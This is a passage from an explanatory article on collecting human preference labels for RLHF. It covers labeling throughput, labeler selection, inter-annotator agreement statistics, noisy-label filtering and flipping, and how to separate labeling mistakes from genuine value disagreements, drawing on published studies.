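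Meta's project was much larger. Its last weekly batch had 45 times as many comparisons as its first, and the average example had grown from 547 tokens to 1,008, so labelers had roughly 80 times as much text to judge. At 4 to 7 minutes per comparison, the last batch would take about 400 to 700 people working full-time for a week. This estimate is rough because the conversations had multiple turns and the labelers also wrote the prompts. Meta attributes the growth to hiring more labelers and to labelers getting faster with practice.

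Here too, the comparisons became harder as the model improved, and the share of pairs that labelers rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the labelers' choice on 80.7% of the pairs they had rated significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the negligible ones, where guessing would give about 50%. *Llama 2* reports that labelers also agree with one another less on such pairs. A team that keeps its labels current therefore pays for comparisons on which people disagree more.

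Older data remained useful after newer data arrived. Meta trained one version of Llama 2 only on responses from the version before it, and the new model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without using a reward model's scores. Llama 3 labelers could also edit the response they had chosen, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited version on top.

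### Does labeling hold up frontier training?

Labeling speed may make it hard to keep labels current because the most capable models now produce work that takes longer to compare. A labeler can compare two chat responses in minutes, but comparing two large computer programs, or the results of two long runs by an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using tools), may take hours. If each comparison took two hours, a team of 40 people working 40 hours a week would finish 800 a week. They would need two and a half weeks to reach the 2,000 comparisons at which reward models began to learn in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Collecting 22,000 comparisons in five weeks, as Anthropic did in 2022, would take 220 people.

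Labelers also need the right expertise. According to Lambert, labeling vendors have more demand than they can meet, and they tend to favor customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers have to book labeling for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. Vendors assign their workers much as AI companies assign computing time, so buyers can't always postpone the work if they realize the data would be more useful later.

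Labels can arrive too late to be useful for the current model, but delays in improving the model can also waste labeling work. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract without a better model to sample from, and must keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model they don't trust. Data that a team can't use promptly often goes stale, and he thinks that millions of dollars' worth probably never contributes to a final model. These are one practitioner's observations, though he has direct experience of buying such data.

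The InstructGPT researchers, however, described the cost of their data and computing as modest compared with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. That comparison is dated, because their 40 or so labelers judged much shorter work than today's agents produce. It also leaves out time, and inexpensive labeling can still cause a long delay.

A better reason for doubt is that labelers can work at the same time. A thousand qualified people can make a thousand two-hour comparisons in two hours. Hiring more people can't make each comparison faster, but two hours matters little in a weekly cycle. Longer tasks mainly raise the number of people required. Meta's 45-fold increase over 14 batches shows how quickly a rich company can expand a workforce when the work doesn't need rare expertise.

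A team working in batches can keep training against the current reward model while the labelers work, until over-optimization sets in. The system Ziegler and colleagues built paused instead. If labels arrive half as often, the team gets half as many rounds over the same distance d. This lowers the gold score by b·d·log 2, according to the formula from Gao and colleagues. So slow labeling would often produce a somewhat worse model rather than a delay.

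Much of building a model doesn't require fresh comparisons. Pretraining uses none, and a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding. Lambert writes that buying demonstrations, which people write for a model to imitate, is less urgent, partly because they don't depend on the current policy the way comparisons do. He also writes that many new teams skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or existing reward models. The balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, so outsiders can't tell how often the leading companies wait for labelers.

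Labeling speed probably does not constrain a large developer much for ordinary chat, because the developer can hire more people and refresh its labels every week or two. It is more likely to slow training on long, specialized work that cannot be checked automatically. To train a model to write legal briefs, for instance, a developer may need lawyers to spend hours on each comparison and to judge new briefs after every round of training. The developer can recruit more lawyers by paying more, but only while there are qualified ones willing to do the work.

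## Choosing labelers and measuring how far they agree

A developer training a model to write legal briefs needs lawyers as labelers. Almost anyone could label ordinary chat, so the developer has to decide whom to ask. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a labeling company, after testing a larger pool of candidates in four ways.

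Two of the tests measured agreement with the researchers. In one, candidates flagged sensitive text (anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content). In the other, they ranked several responses to the same prompt. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, because the researchers wanted a team that covered many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographics, they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on flagging and rankings and a writing grade of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment.

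The researchers kept the labeling team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who were labeling full-time. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most labelers spoke English as their main language, and about 96% of the data was in English.

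Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group does not represent everyone who will use the models. They describe InstructGPT as aligned to these labelers' preferences, which were influenced by the researchers' instructions and by being paid for the work. The researchers also changed the instructions during the project, asking labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler, comparing the same two responses, could therefore choose differently in each task just by following the instructions.

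For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI put new labelers through paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of their data and kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select for agreement and measured it only afterwards.

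### How screening can raise agreement

Screening labelers for agreement can raise the agreement rate by narrowing the range of preferences in the group. Suppose 70% of candidates prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. When two responses differ mainly in length, two random candidates agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the researchers prefer short answers and hire only candidates who agree with them, the rate rises to 100% because they have excluded the other 30%, even though no one is labeling more carefully. In practice, screening also removes careless people, which is a better reason for agreement to rise, but researchers can't tell from the agreement rate alone which effect raised it.

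The InstructGPT figures don't show this effect, however. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, a difference larger than the reported margins of error. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, which weakens the test. Still, the result is a reason to treat the effect of screening as plausible but not directly supported by evidence.

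The researchers also checked whether their reward models had learned the tastes of particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data it had trained on. The gap is small, so the labelers evidently had similar preferences. But if all five groups had passed the same screening, the test can't show how well the reward model would predict the choices of people who failed the screening.

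### Published agreement rates

Two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If each of two labelers picks the first response half the time, they agree by chance 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 72% then gives κ = (0.72 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.44, so the labelers are 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

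The correction for chance depends on how evenly labelers choose between the first and second responses. If both labelers picked the first response 80% of the time, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and an agreement rate of 72% would give a kappa of only 0.125. The kappas below assume an even split, which is reasonable if the responses appear in random order.

The table also includes *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project that collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety.

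| Project | Whose choices | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | Two labelers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
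| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| | Two researchers, after discussion | About 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | About 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two labelers, helpfulness | 69.0% | 50% | 0.38 |
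| | Two labelers, safety | 66.5% | 50% | 0.33 |
| | Two labelers, overall preference | 61.7% | 50% | 0.23 |

The 2019 rates look low because people chose the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%. After the correction, the 2019 researchers agreed about as well as the 2020 researchers, but the 2019 labelers did much worse. The main text of the 2019 paper attributes the 38% and 46% to researchers paired with labelers, but this table follows the more detailed breakdown in the appendix.

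Agreement rates also depend on whose choices the researchers compared. Casper and colleagues cite a range of 63% to 77%, but the 63% is agreement between Anthropic researchers and labelers who had not been trained to match them, while the 77% is agreement among labelers. Bai and colleagues based the 63% on only about 320 comparisons, which they suspect were unrepresentative because their reward model's accuracy was also several points lower on them.

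Labelers agree less on harder comparisons. In the 2020 project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a model's summary with a human-written one.

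Researchers also affect the agreement rate by choosing which comparisons to count. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where the labeler or the researcher had no preference, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

Agreement also depends on what labelers are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 5 to 7 percentage points higher when labelers judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. One explanation is that an overall preference also requires them to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Separate questions leave that decision to the developer, who has to make it during training.

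The 95% rate for researchers covers only comparisons they had discussed with each other. Researchers can change a label after a discussion because they noticed an oversight or because a colleague talked them out of a preference, so this rate doesn't show that the other disagreements were mistakes.

### One label or several

Most teams collect one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did this to save money. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to cover more comparisons, even though the majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers more often than a single label did (77% against 72%).

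A reward model can average out labelers' mistakes even when each comparison has only one label, because careless choices with no consistent bias tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, even though it had learned from the labelers.

A team can measure average agreement by having more than one person label just a sample of the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each, which increased the total number of labels by about 20%. A smaller sample is often enough. If two people label the same 500 comparisons and agree on 72% of them, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points. At 4 minutes each, the 500 extra labels take 33 hours.

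Repeating the same type of comparison can also show whether labelers' standards are drifting. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and labelers preferred each kind at a roughly constant rate over time.

A sample shows how often labelers disagree, but not which of the remaining comparisons they would disagree about. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting several labels per example could identify the cases where a single model is unlikely to suit all the labelers. A few labels can still miss disagreement. If opinion on a comparison is evenly split, three labelers will all make the same choice 25% of the time, and five will do so one time in sixteen. At 4 minutes per label, five labels on each of 100,000 comparisons would take about 33,000 hours, compared with 6,700 for single labels.

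### What 72% agreement can mean

Labelers can disagree because of labeling error, where someone makes a choice they would withdraw on reflection, or because of value disagreement, where people consistently want different things from a response. An agreement rate does not show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

Suppose first that every comparison has a right answer, and that each labeler finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

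q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72

The solution above one half is q = (1 + √0.44)/2, or about 0.83, where 0.44 is the kappa from before. So if all disagreement is error, each labeler is right about 83% of the time, considerably more often than the 72% of the time that two labelers agree.

A majority of three is right when all three labelers are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.92

If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, this majority should agree with the researcher about 78% of the time, since they agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%.

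The prediction fits well, but it would fit equally well if nobody made mistakes, so the fit doesn't show that the disagreement was error. In the example of the first date at the beach, suppose 83% of people care most about the young man's nerves and prefer Summary A, while 17% think it matters more that the couple have only just met and prefer Summary B. Two random people from this population agree 72% of the time. A majority of three picks A 92% of the time and agrees with a randomly chosen researcher 78% of the time. These numbers are the same as before because the calculation uses only the probability that a person chooses A, whatever the reason.

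A mixture of real disagreement and mistakes can produce the same split. If 91% of people prefer summary A and everyone accidentally picks the summary they like less 9% of the time, about 83% of choices again go to A. If the other 17% were mistakes, the reward model should ignore them, but if they were real preferences, ignoring them gives those people the summary they like less.

The measured rise from 72% to 77% with a vote of three is evidence that many comparisons have a majority on one side and a sizable minority on the other. If people were instead unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 56%, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a vote of three would also agree with a researcher only 72% of the time, because its result on the evenly split comparisons would be arbitrary. The calculation assumed that all comparisons are equally contentious. Some variation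 would put the prediction slightly below 78%, which also fits the measured 77%, although a gap of one point could easily be chance.

Adding more labelers helps less and less. With five labelers, the majority would be right 96% of the time, but its agreement with a researcher would rise only to 81%. No number of labelers could raise that agreement above 83%, because the researcher is wrong, or in the minority, 17% of the time.

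### Removing or reversing doubtful labels

Many teams try to improve their data by removing labels they don't trust. If each comparison has a right answer, this helps only under narrow conditions. Labels that are right 60% of the time still favor the correct answer on average, so they are worth keeping unless they displace better data. Labels that are right 50% of the time carry no information. If a team could identify labels that are right only 30% of the time, reversing them would be better than removing them, because the reversed labels would be right 70% of the time.

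This may explain why filtering generally hurt the reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where even the doubtful labels were apparently right more often than wrong. The researchers did filter the data they used to choose between reward models, keeping only labels they expected to match their own choices 80% of the time. Noise is a bigger problem when comparing reward models, because a few points of accuracy can decide which one looks best.

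Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the comparisons that more than one person had labeled in the same dataset. In one comparison, 22 people voted on two summaries of a post about a road trip and split 11 to 11. In another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 examples each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set.

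The reward model trained on the set with a spread of agreement was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate by a clear margin. The low-agreement result is unsurprising, because a reward model can learn from an 11-to-11 vote only that the two summaries deserve about the same score.

The reward models also learned different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The high-agreement model matched the experts more closely on whether a summary was factually consistent with the article (0.75, against 0.35 for the mixed model). The mixed model matched them more closely on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on whether the summary included the important content (0.74 against 0.51). So keeping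 only the comparisons everyone agrees on may produce a reward model that detects factual errors but is worse at judging which content is important.

Gooding and Mansoor also trained small summarization models against the four reward models, and the mixed set again came out ahead on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. This is weak evidence, because Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labelers' choices only about 57% of the time for their starting models and about 50% for trained policies. The random set was similar in composition to the mixed set and did about as well in some results, so a team could get most of the benefit by not filtering for agreement.

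Other researchers reversed suspect labels instead of dropping them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks comparisons by preference strength, a measure of how strongly a set of reward models favors the recorded choice. The weakest 20% significantly harmed a reward model trained on them, and reversing those labels let it learn more. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that contradicted a model's prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons, and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. A policy trained on the resulting labels beat the starting model by more than a policy trained on the original labels did.

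Those shares are close to what the earlier calculation predicts. An agreement rate of 72%, as in the Reddit data, implies that 17% of labels go against the majority, while a rate of 63% implies about 25%. The match may be partly luck, since the 63% comes from a small sample. But it suggests that the method replaces minority choices with majority ones, because a model trained on everyone's labels learns the majority's taste, and the method reverses the labels that model disagrees with. A judge with typical preferences would then like the policy better whether or not the original labels were mistakes.

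*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of error, with 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF counted as noisy. If that many labels were wrong at random, no reward model could match more than 61% of labels on new comparisons. Yet in a small sample, Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with labelers more often than the researchers did, and the researchers agreed with them on about 63% of comparisons. The model was several points more accurate on the full test set. Either the estimate is too high, or much of what it counts as noise follows patterns that a reward model can learn. The paper treats noise as depending on the example, which fits the second explanation.

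### Reversing labels on purpose

Adding wrong labels on purpose is a more direct way to measure how much they matter. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed a random share of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the result. Accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. The reward models did become less confident, giving the better response probabilities closer to 50%.

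Both results follow from the Bradley-Terry model. If a labeler would choose A with probability P, and someone then reverses a random share s of the labels, the recorded choice is A with probability

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(P − 0.5)

If P = 90% and s = 30%, the recorded choice is A 66% of the time. A is still chosen more often, so a reward model with enough data ranks the two responses correctly and its accuracy doesn't suffer. But the score gap that best fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. If the team leaves β unchanged, the KL penalty counts for about three times as much relative to the reward, and the policy learns less from the same comparison. The team could lower β to correct for this, but only if it noticed the problem, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

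Random errors also make each label less informative. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, each label on a close pair is only (1 − 2s)² times as informative, so reversing 30% of labels is roughly like throwing away five sixths of them. However, accuracy depends only weakly on the number of labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points each time the number of labels doubled, and at that rate the loss would be about 3 points.

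*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports larger losses. The researchers replaced labels with arbitrary ones, which is milder than reversing them because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by luck. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels arbitrary, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. When every label was arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%, close to guessing. The first drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% under a different kind of error that the researchers consider harmless.

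The later drops are too large to dismiss in this way, and they were uneven. With three quarters of the labels arbitrary, the reward model still got 87% of the ordinary chat comparisons right but only 55% of the hard ones. A reward model can therefore look robust to noise on a dataset of mostly easy comparisons even if it has become nearly useless on close calls, where labelers also agree least.

All of these experiments spread the errors at random, but people's mistakes tend to have causes. The training method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, that the chance of a reversed label depends on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other. Such errors do occur in practice. Anthropic told its labelers to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, yet Bai and colleagues found that the labelers often preferred responses containing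 web links that didn't work.

Extra labels don't fix an error like this. Suppose 60% of labelers choose the response with the fake link because they don't click on it. A majority of three would choose it 65% of the time, so voting makes the data slightly worse. A reward model trained on single labels would learn to score fake links higher, and more labels would only make that result more certain. The shared habit would also raise the labelers' agreement rate.

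## Telling mistakes from differences in values

An agreement rate alone can't separate mistakes from differences in values, so a team needs more information than a single choice from each labeler. It can ask the same person again, ask for reasons, let labelers discuss the comparison, or check whether the disagreement correlates with labelers' groups or stated values.

### Asking the same person again

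Suppose labelers judge the same comparison twice, far enough apart to have forgotten their first answer. If all disagreement comes from random mistakes, a labeler repeats their first choice 72% of the time, as often as a colleague would match it. If nobody makes mistakes, the labeler repeats it every time. In the mixed example from the last section, 91% of people prefer Summary A and everyone makes a mistake 9% of the time, so a labeler repeats their choice 0.91² + 0.09² = 84% of the time.

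More generally, let p be the probability that a given labeler chooses A. Then

self-agreement − agreement between two labelers = 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across labelers. If everyone has the same p, the gap is zero, however noisy the labels are. A large gap means that people differ from one another in a stable way.

Published retests of preferences are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one response with notes about the participant and the other without them. Ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". If the two sessions were independent, the 68.0% rate implies that people picked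 their usual favorite about 80% of the time.

That is a lot of noise, especially since the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But participants could also answer "about the same", and anyone who did so the second time counted as not repeating their choice. The standard error is over 5 percentage points, and larger still if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Subtracting the figure from the 72% for summaries also wouldn't give a meaningful result, because the two rates come from different comparisons.

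Results in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggest that people applied different standards, but that each person applied theirs consistently. Participants rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original, though this is a lenient test of consistency. Agreement between people was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

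A retest separates random choices from stable ones, which is not quite the same as separating mistakes from values. A labeler who never clicks on links will make the same mistake both times, preferring the response with the fake link. A labeler who contradicts themselves may still have a weak preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, mention an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time, yet training on their labels can be defensible.

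Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the standard error of one labeler's self-agreement rate is about 9 points, which is too large to tell 72% from 84%. Pooling the 800 repeats from 40 labelers would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points, and labeling them would take 53 hours at 4 minutes each. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retesting can encourage tired labelers to be careless and lower their standards, which would make them look noisier than they usually are.

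### Asking for reasons and letting labelers talk

A labeler's stated reason can show whether a choice was a mistake or a matter of taste, which repeated choices alone cannot show. For example, a labeler who prefers a response "because it cites a source" has made a mistake if the source does not exist, while one who writes "I only wanted three sentences" has expressed a taste.

The best evidence on why people disagree comes from natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. They disagree a lot, even though the task sounds objective. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels if they were unsure, yet 83% of responses contained only one. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between people rather than from people who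 couldn't decide. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which analyzes the explanations in the same dataset, found that people often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different parts of the sentence, so they were in effect answering different questions.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted such explanations into types and found that two people who gave the same type of reason were highly likely to choose the same label. Choosing the same label is a less reliable sign that people reasoned the same way. In about 13% of the earlier dataset, people who had chosen the same label understood the text differently, and a dataset that records only choices will miss these differences.

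It is uncertain whether this carries over to comparisons of chat responses, because labelers there are asked what is better and not only what is true. Labelers may also give the reasons they think are expected, as with the explanations in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Discussion lets one labeler point out what another missed, but people may also just give way to a colleague. This makes the 95% agreement between OpenAI's researchers after discussion hard to interpret. A better test would have each person choose again in private a few days later and explain any change of mind. If they name a fact they had overlooked, the first choice was probably a mistake. If two people can each explain the other's view and still disagree, they more likely differ in values. Groups can also compromise without anyone's preference changing, so the agreed answer alone is weak evidence of what the members wanted.

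### Checking whether disagreement follows groups

Careless mistakes should not depend much on a labeler's country or politics, so a difference between groups suggests another cause. Researchers can look for these differences only if they know the labelers' backgrounds. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that developers of major models have virtually stopped publishing this information since 2022.

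Three public datasets help fill the gap. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Participants talked with language models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. For DICES (2023), Aroyo and colleagues deliberately recruited a wide range of people to judge the safety of AI, so that others could compare ratings across demographic categories. Meta's Community Alignment dataset accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which argues that existing ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences. Its researchers see the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step, and don't claim that models should follow every preference.

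A difference between group averages is hard to interpret without knowing how much people within each group disagree. In a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth cited by Chua and colleagues, 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favored equal treatment. If everyone else in each group took the opposite side, two Malay respondents would agree 61% of the time, two East Malaysians 55%, and one person from each group 43%. Although the groups clearly differ, two people from the same group would still disagree about four times in ten. A model that predicted people's answers from their group alone would get many of them wrong.

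Conversely, people may disagree for stable personal reasons that no demographic category captures. *PluriHarms* (2026) tested this more directly, using people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Models adapted to individual raters predicted the ratings significantly better than models built around the consensus. All the raters were in the United States and judged only English prompts, so the dataset cannot show how opinions vary between countries.

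Even a clear difference between groups of labelers might not reflect different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If people in different countries read the word differently, their choices will differ by country even when they want the same things. A retest won't detect this, because each person applies their own reading consistently. Clearer instructions might remove this disagreement, but they wouldn't remove one caused by different values.

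### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied what labelers disagreed about, using two datasets made up largely of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four labelers each. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five labelers who scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, and the researchers restored them.

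The researchers counted a pair of responses as disputed if labelers preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, labelers strongly preferred opposite responses. Wavering between two similar responses is a poor explanation for such strong disagreement.

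The researchers then developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
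| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Labelers disagreed over responses to an underspecified prompt that asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Labelers disagreed over style when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response used 356 words and the other 53. They disagreed over refusal when a user wanted concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response declined while the other helped. Another disagreement involved an error. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group,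 and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than labelers' mistakes, and that over 75% are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The examples make this plausible, but the numbers don't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the prompts and responses. When three of them classified the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

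This way of inferring causes can also mislead. Suppose a tired labeler clicks at random and disagrees with the other labelers about a pair whose responses differ in length. A researcher who later reads the pair may well attribute the dispute to length. To show that length caused it, the researcher would need to know how many undisputed pairs differ in length by as much.

The "errors" row covers flaws in the responses, which labelers may miss or may notice and weigh differently, so it doesn't measure labeling error either. Xu and colleagues read the study as showing that under 25% of disputes are pure annotation error, but a careless choice could have caused a dispute in any row. The study does establish that labelers had something real to disagree about in most disputes, but not how often they would disagree in the same way a week later.

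### Are the labels preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should work out what people's choices reflect before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. People may also form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so that a different wording produces a different answer. Other answers come from confusion about the task, and some reflect real preferences, which can be only half formed.

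To test for this, they searched PRISM for cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on nearly identical prompts. They found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20%. However, the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, and a participant can reasonably score two different responses differently. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold and report a rate of 55% among 43,933 pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

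They then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model all matched. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 confusion and 1 a half-formed preference. One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

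These cases are persuasive individually, but they can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers left out everyone who was consistent. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result follows partly from their method, since they diagnosed a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

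Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* ratings to test whether wording affects how people rate harm. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated from 0 to 100, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

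The same paper's broader figure, 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings out of 673, is less convincing because it includes the four pairs of prompts in which the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. So in close to half of the "inconsistencies", people were noticing a difference that the researchers had noticed too.

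The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here, and nobody rated anything twice. For each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, the measure is

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random)

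Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One person rates them all 90. Another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same ratings next week. The measure may well count the second person as more inconsistent, although they judged each prompt on its merits. It can pick up people who answer at random, but it also picks up people who make distinctions within a theme.

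The researchers kept the lower-scoring half of the raters, repeatedly sampled five of them per prompt and took the majority, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. This changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with using all the raters, while keeping only the higher-scoring half changed 11. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, but if 17 is 18.6% of them, there were about 91. When opinion is close to evenly split, the majority can also change from one sample of five to the next, and the paper doesn't report how many labels change when half of the raters are removed at random.

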